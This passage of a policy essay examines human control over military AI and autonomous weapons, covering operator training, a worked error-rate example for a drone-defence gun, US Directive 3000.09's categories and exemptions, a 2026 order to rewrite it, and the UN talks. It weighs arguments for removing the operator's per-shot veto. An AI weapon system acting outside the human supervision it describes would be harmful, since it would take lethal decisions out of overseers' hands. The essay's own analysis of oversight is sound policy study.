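These measures may help a force buy and maintain AI, but they do not certify that someone can supervise a particular weapon. According to Kahn and colleagues, all West Point cadets study the basics of AI and of working with it, whatever their main subject. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration that asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and guard against automation bias. Each state sets the content and pass mark of that training.

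Pressure for speed could make such training harder to keep up. The US Navy department's new AI strategy calls for better AI literacy and for continuous updates to systems, tactics and training. It also treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. If the software changes faster than the courses, operators will supervise a system they have not been trained on. President Trump has ordered an update to the directive on autonomous weapons, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the standards operators train to may change as well.

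### Should better systems need less skill?

Many engineers would regard all this training as a sign of bad design, because a good machine should be easy to use and an army at war cannot spend years preparing each operator. Ukraine's guided drones have already cut the time it takes to learn to hit a target, and nobody would want pilots to struggle with jammed video links again. Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the US Air Force, goes further, arguing in Stassis (2026), *'Let the AI do it'*, that machines can sometimes outperform human operators in combat.

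A milder version of this view is that operators need some skill, but not an engineer's. FedTech's *Digital Transformation Teams Are a Core Part of the Marines’ AI Strategy* (2026), reporting on a talk by the AI lead in the Marines' data office, says that troops don't need to understand the algorithms inside a neural network but should know how to tinker with AI tools. That seems right for weapon operators too, if tinkering includes finding out where a tool fails. The operator can learn that the gun mislabels drones in fog without knowing the mathematics behind the label.

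The case for reducing the skill operators need is strongest for tasks that exist only because the machine is awkward to use, such as holding a drone steady or copying coordinates between screens. It is weaker for catching the machine's mistakes, which can take more skill as the machine improves.

Suppose the depot gun makes 1,000 recommendations to fire and 10 are wrong. The operator catches 8 of the 10 but also refuses 2 per cent of the correct ones, or about 20. The check therefore lets about 2.5 attackers through for every friendly drone it saves. If a better classifier makes only one mistake in 1,000, the same operator will save 0.8 of a friendly drone on average and still refuse about 20 correct recommendations. The check then lets about 25 attackers through for every friendly drone it saves. To bring that back to 2.5, the operator would have to refuse only 0.2 per cent of the correct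 recommendations.

This supports Kendall's argument, because it shows that an average operator can make a very good machine perform worse. Removing the operator's check on each shot may then be sensible for a gun that shoots only at uncrewed drones. People would still set its no-fire zones and decide when to arm it, which van Diggelen and colleagues call prior control. That gives them longer to think, but they know less about the situation in which the gun will fire. If crewed aircraft use the same sky, one wrong shot could kill a crew, and it might be well worth refusing 25 correct shots to prevent that. The army would then have to pay for operators good enough to make the check work, however easy the gun is to use.

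## Who must stay in the loop under US policy and in the UN talks

US policy would allow the army to remove the operator's check on each of the depot gun's shots. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), regulates weapons that attack without an operator's approval but does not ban them, and it exempts many defensive weapons from its strictest review.

### The directive's three categories

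The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile sent to destroy any tank of a certain model that it finds in a valley would therefore be autonomous, even though an operator chose the model and the valley.

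Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning that an operator can intervene and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The operator may not be able to stop the first shot. A gun that reported each burst only after firing it could qualify if the operator could still stop it before the damage became unacceptable, so the category covers levels 6 and 7 of the 1978 scale. Other autonomous weapons need not have a supervisor.

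The depot gun would be semi-autonomous with its decision stage at level 5 and operator-supervised at level 6. If it can switch between the two, the directive treats it as autonomous, so the army could not avoid a review by promising to keep it at level 5.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that designers must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force, but it does not define "appropriate". Because the rule mentions commanders as well as operators, the judgment may come hours before an attack, when a commander decides where to send the weapon and what it may attack. A weapon can therefore comply even if nobody approves its individual targets.

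In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in the directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further action by an operator once someone switches it on. The official's statement is true only in the loose sense that a person activates the weapon.

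The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. It must also work against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. But the directive accepts some risk of attacks on the wrong people or objects. It defines minimising failures as reducing such attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

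### Reviews and exemptions

Most other autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

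The first review mainly covers designs and plans. At the second, the officials must verify that tests have shown that the controls, displays and training allow people to exercise judgement. They must also verify that someone will monitor the weapon for changes that could cause failures. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or place of use requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole procedure if there is an urgent military need.

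Four kinds of weapon do not need this senior review, although they still need testing and a legal review:

| Exempt weapon | What it may attack |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode | Targets that an operator has selected |
| Operator-supervised defences of staffed bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against urgent or mass attacks | Equipment, not people |
| Operator-supervised defences of uncrewed vehicles and vessels on deployment | Equipment, not people |
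| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force | Equipment, not people |

If people work at the fuel depot, the gun, which fires unless its operator vetoes the shot within ten seconds, would not need senior review. If the depot is unstaffed, the same gun would need that review, although it would be just as likely to shoot down a friendly aircraft. The exemption makes sense as a way to protect people from attacks that arrive too quickly for anyone to approve a response. But it also covers weapons whose operators have very little time to notice a mistake. Patriot's automatic mode, which shot down the F/A-18, seems to qualify for the exemption.

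It is hard to judge how strict the senior reviews are because the Pentagon does not discuss them. DefenseScoop (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. Either few American weapons were autonomous enough to need a review, or the exemptions covered those that were. After the 2023 revision, an official told DefenseScoop that the new process had begun but that its details were classified.

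The directive does not apply to mines, cyber tools or systems that are not weapons. Decision support software such as Maven therefore appears to fall outside it, which is why CSIS and Tan disagree about whether to expand its definitions or merely update them.

### Training and displays

Each military service must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgement with a particular system. It must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. These duties also apply to semi-autonomous weapons.

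The display must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. It must also show the system's status, and operators need clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off. TNO's naval display might not meet the first requirement, because its "human-approved execution" mode acts when a countdown runs out.

These requirements are sensible, but the directive sets no pass mark and no minimum time for a decision. A service could certify a crew that had completed a course without facing a mislabeled target. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had also completed its training. The second senior review requires a demonstration, so it might catch this problem, but the exempt defensive weapons do not go through it.

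### The order to rewrite it

The 2023 version made the earlier policy easier to follow. It grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews. But experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the Pentagon's 2023 directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, but it may have issued one without announcing it. The memorandum did not itself cancel the directive, so the 2023 text probably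 still applied.

The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon could meet that definition if its operator learned about a shot only afterwards and could then switch the weapon off, so level 7 would be enough if the new directive relied on this definition.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, told a Senate hearing in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited lessons from the war with Iran and argued that policy should account for different levels of risk. A drone looking for sea mines in the Strait of Hormuz is unlike an interceptor in space that must hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. The hearing also covered a request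 to raise the budget of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion.

Senator Ruben Gallego worries more about a hasty rewrite of the directive. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians in countries that host American bases. An enemy might deliberately trigger such an incident, hoping the host country would restrict American access. Gallego asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by recommendations from decision support systems, which the current directive barely covers.

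Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision and co-wrote the aircraft identification experiments, was less worried about the update. He told NOTUS that the current directive was designed to adapt to new technology and that the military would want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress should put into law the human role in decisions to use force.

A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require that humans be able to supervise systems, stop them, and take manual control as a fallback. It would also require records of how a system selected its targets, and forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

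Read strictly, the supervision requirement goes further than the directive because it would rule out weapons that nobody can stop after launch. It would still allow the depot gun to fire unless the operator vetoed it. The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and NOTUS notes that the bill does not explain what that judgment would involve.

The draft was not law in the summer. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its own version on 22 July, while the Senate had failed to open debate on its bill. Both versions would create a system for reporting AI incidents. This would help show how often operators prevent mistakes, which is hard to know without a record of near misses.

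### What the targeting doctrine adds

The joint targeting doctrine of April 2026, which the Pentagon approved without an announcement, discusses removing people from decisions more openly. Besides the shift to AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it, the doctrine says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems", NDTV reported. These ideas appear in a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they do not themselves authorise such systems.

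In response, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The table shows where these statements and the directive's categories fall on the 1978 scale if the "action" is an attack.

| Policy or statement | Role of the human | Level of the decision to attack |
|---|---|---|
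| Directive, semi-autonomous weapons | Selects the target or specific group | 1–5 |
| Directive, operator-supervised weapons | Can stop the engagement | 6–7 |
| Directive, other autonomous weapons | May have no part after activation | 8–10 |
| Doctrine, current practice | Initiates actions | 1–5 |
| Doctrine, future practice | Monitors actions that AI initiates | 6–7 |
| Doctrine, possible later systems | None, if "completely autonomous" is literal | 10 |
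| Pentagon official's statement | Always in the loop for critical decisions | 1–5 for those decisions |

The official's statement describes current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. "Initiates" is also ambiguous. If AI begins a search for launchers and then asks permission to attack one, it has initiated an action, but the decision to attack is still at level 5. If it begins the attack itself while a human monitors, that decision is at level 6 at best.

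The statement also depends on which decisions the Pentagon considers critical. Arming a defensive gun for the night might count, in which case a human would be in the loop for that decision but not for the shots. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not include any. Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automation they use.

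### From meaningful control to context-appropriate control

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Campaigners there have long sought "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Sharkey says this includes time to deliberate and a way to call off the attack. A person who approves a target without seeing any evidence does not have meaningful control, even if they have full authority to refuse.

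Supporters of the phrase disagree about how much it requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept a veto for some defensive weapons, while Sharkey would not.

The expert group in Geneva has since moved towards "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' "control", and lets the amount of each vary with the situation. States can agree on it more easily because each side can read its own position into it. One government could argue that a veto is appropriate for a gun defending a depot against drones, and another that approval is needed if friendly aircraft share the airspace. States can use the phrase as a rule only if they also agree on which features of the context matter, such as the presence of civilians, the type of target or the time available.

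### The 2026 review conference

According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the expert group had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules before the conference in November 2026, but not on whether the rules should be legally binding, which became the main dispute.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on them, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026). This is notable because Ukraine has tested a fully autonomous drone in war, though it also has an interest in limiting Russia's autonomous drones.

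The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. The Greek site InfoCom (2026) reports that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections to procedure, and that delegates argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

In the end, states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and the ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one.

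The ICRC also pointed out that in a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations on an instrument. At least 35 of those states do not belong to the convention. InfoCom reports that some observers want governments to consider a separate process that does not need every state's consent. States banned anti-personnel mines that way in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would leave out several of the armed forces most likely to use such weapons, though it might still influence what their allies buy.

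### Which human the rules mean

A rule that requires "human control" could refer to several people, who make decisions at different times and know different things. The US directive gives duties to all of them:

| Person | When they can affect an attack | Duty under the directive | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Years before | Build controls and displays that allow human judgement | Where the military will use the weapon |
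| Tester | Before fielding, and after changes | Test it realistically, including for unexpected behaviour | What the enemy will try next |
| Commander | Before and during a mission | Use it within its design, testing and approval | What will enter the area later |
| Operator | During the engagement | Use it with care and follow the law and the rules of engagement | What the sensors have missed |

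The depot gun's designers, testers and operator cannot substitute for one another. The designers and testers can make sure that the veto button works and that the gun's labels are usually right, but they cannot know that a friendly drone will return early tonight. The operator may know about the drone but cannot fix a classifier that fails in fog.

Designers and testers can also be in short supply. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

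Monitoring of fielded systems also looks weak. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach staff the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are too few to show how common these gaps in monitoring are across the Pentagon, and some were at an early stage. But operators depend on this monitoring to learn that an update has changed how a weapon fails.

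The philosopher Jovana Davidovic proposes a way to make such rules more precise. In a 2025 comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, summarised by PRIO (2025), the Oslo peace research institute, Davidovic argues that calls for meaningful control or appropriate judgement are too vague to guide policy. A policy should state the purpose of involving humans, the type of involvement and its target, meaning what exactly the policy governs. For the depot gun, three such rules might be:

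| Purpose | Type of involvement | What the rule governs | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid hitting friendly aircraft | An informed veto, with at least 8 seconds to check | Each burst | Operator |
| Make someone answerable for using the gun | A signed order with limits on time and area | Arming the gun | Commander |
| Find new faults after an update | A repeat of the planted-error test | Each software version | Tester |

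Stating the purpose of human control also helps to determine whether better technology could make the operator unnecessary. If the operator is there only to reduce errors, a sufficiently accurate gun might do better without a human checking each shot. But someone would still need to answer for the decision to use it, however accurate it was. People who believe that a machine should never decide to kill a person would object even to a perfectly accurate weapon. Governments that agree on the words "human control" may have different purposes, and will then disagree about when a machine is good enough.

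### Should one requirement apply to every weapon?

The simplest fixed requirement would be that a person must approve every attack. Its main advantage is that a commander under pressure could not reinterpret it as easily as a requirement for "appropriate" judgement. It would also be safer for people near the target, because the weapon would not attack unless someone approved.

Approval can also limit the harm from a software fault. If an update makes a type of bus look like a launcher, every autonomous weapon with that update could attack such buses until somebody notices. Operators who had to approve each attack would have a chance to stop the first one. They could also consider things that a target label leaves out, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. If all countries accepted the same requirement, none would have to give up speed while its enemies kept it.

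The case against a universal requirement for human approval is strongest in missile defence. Suppose that, of the 90 seconds available, the sensors need 20 to confirm a launch and the interceptor Michael described needs 60 to reach its target. A person then has ten seconds to understand the warning and approve the interception. If the person hesitates, the missile may kill far more people than a mistaken interception would. Requiring approval for a drone that destroys sea mines in a closed area would also add little protection if no people are nearby.

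A fixed requirement can produce approvals that mean little, such as the 20-second checks officers described in Gaza. It is also hard to verify. The depot gun looks the same at levels 5 and 6, and an army could switch between them in software after inspectors left. Records of each decision could help, but armies are unlikely to share them with an enemy during a war.

These objections are convincing for defences against missiles and uncrewed drones, but much less so for attacks on people, where there is often more time and a wrong decision is harder to justify. The ICRC similarly wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the others. Requiring strict approval for attacks on people, and minimum standards of time and information for supervised defences, would be more useful than setting one level for every weapon.

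A rule based only on the type of target would still leave a large gap. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for propane tanks. Its software was therefore choosing among objects, but in a city, and nobody could call it off. A treaty would also have to limit where weapons may choose their own targets, even when the targets are equipment.
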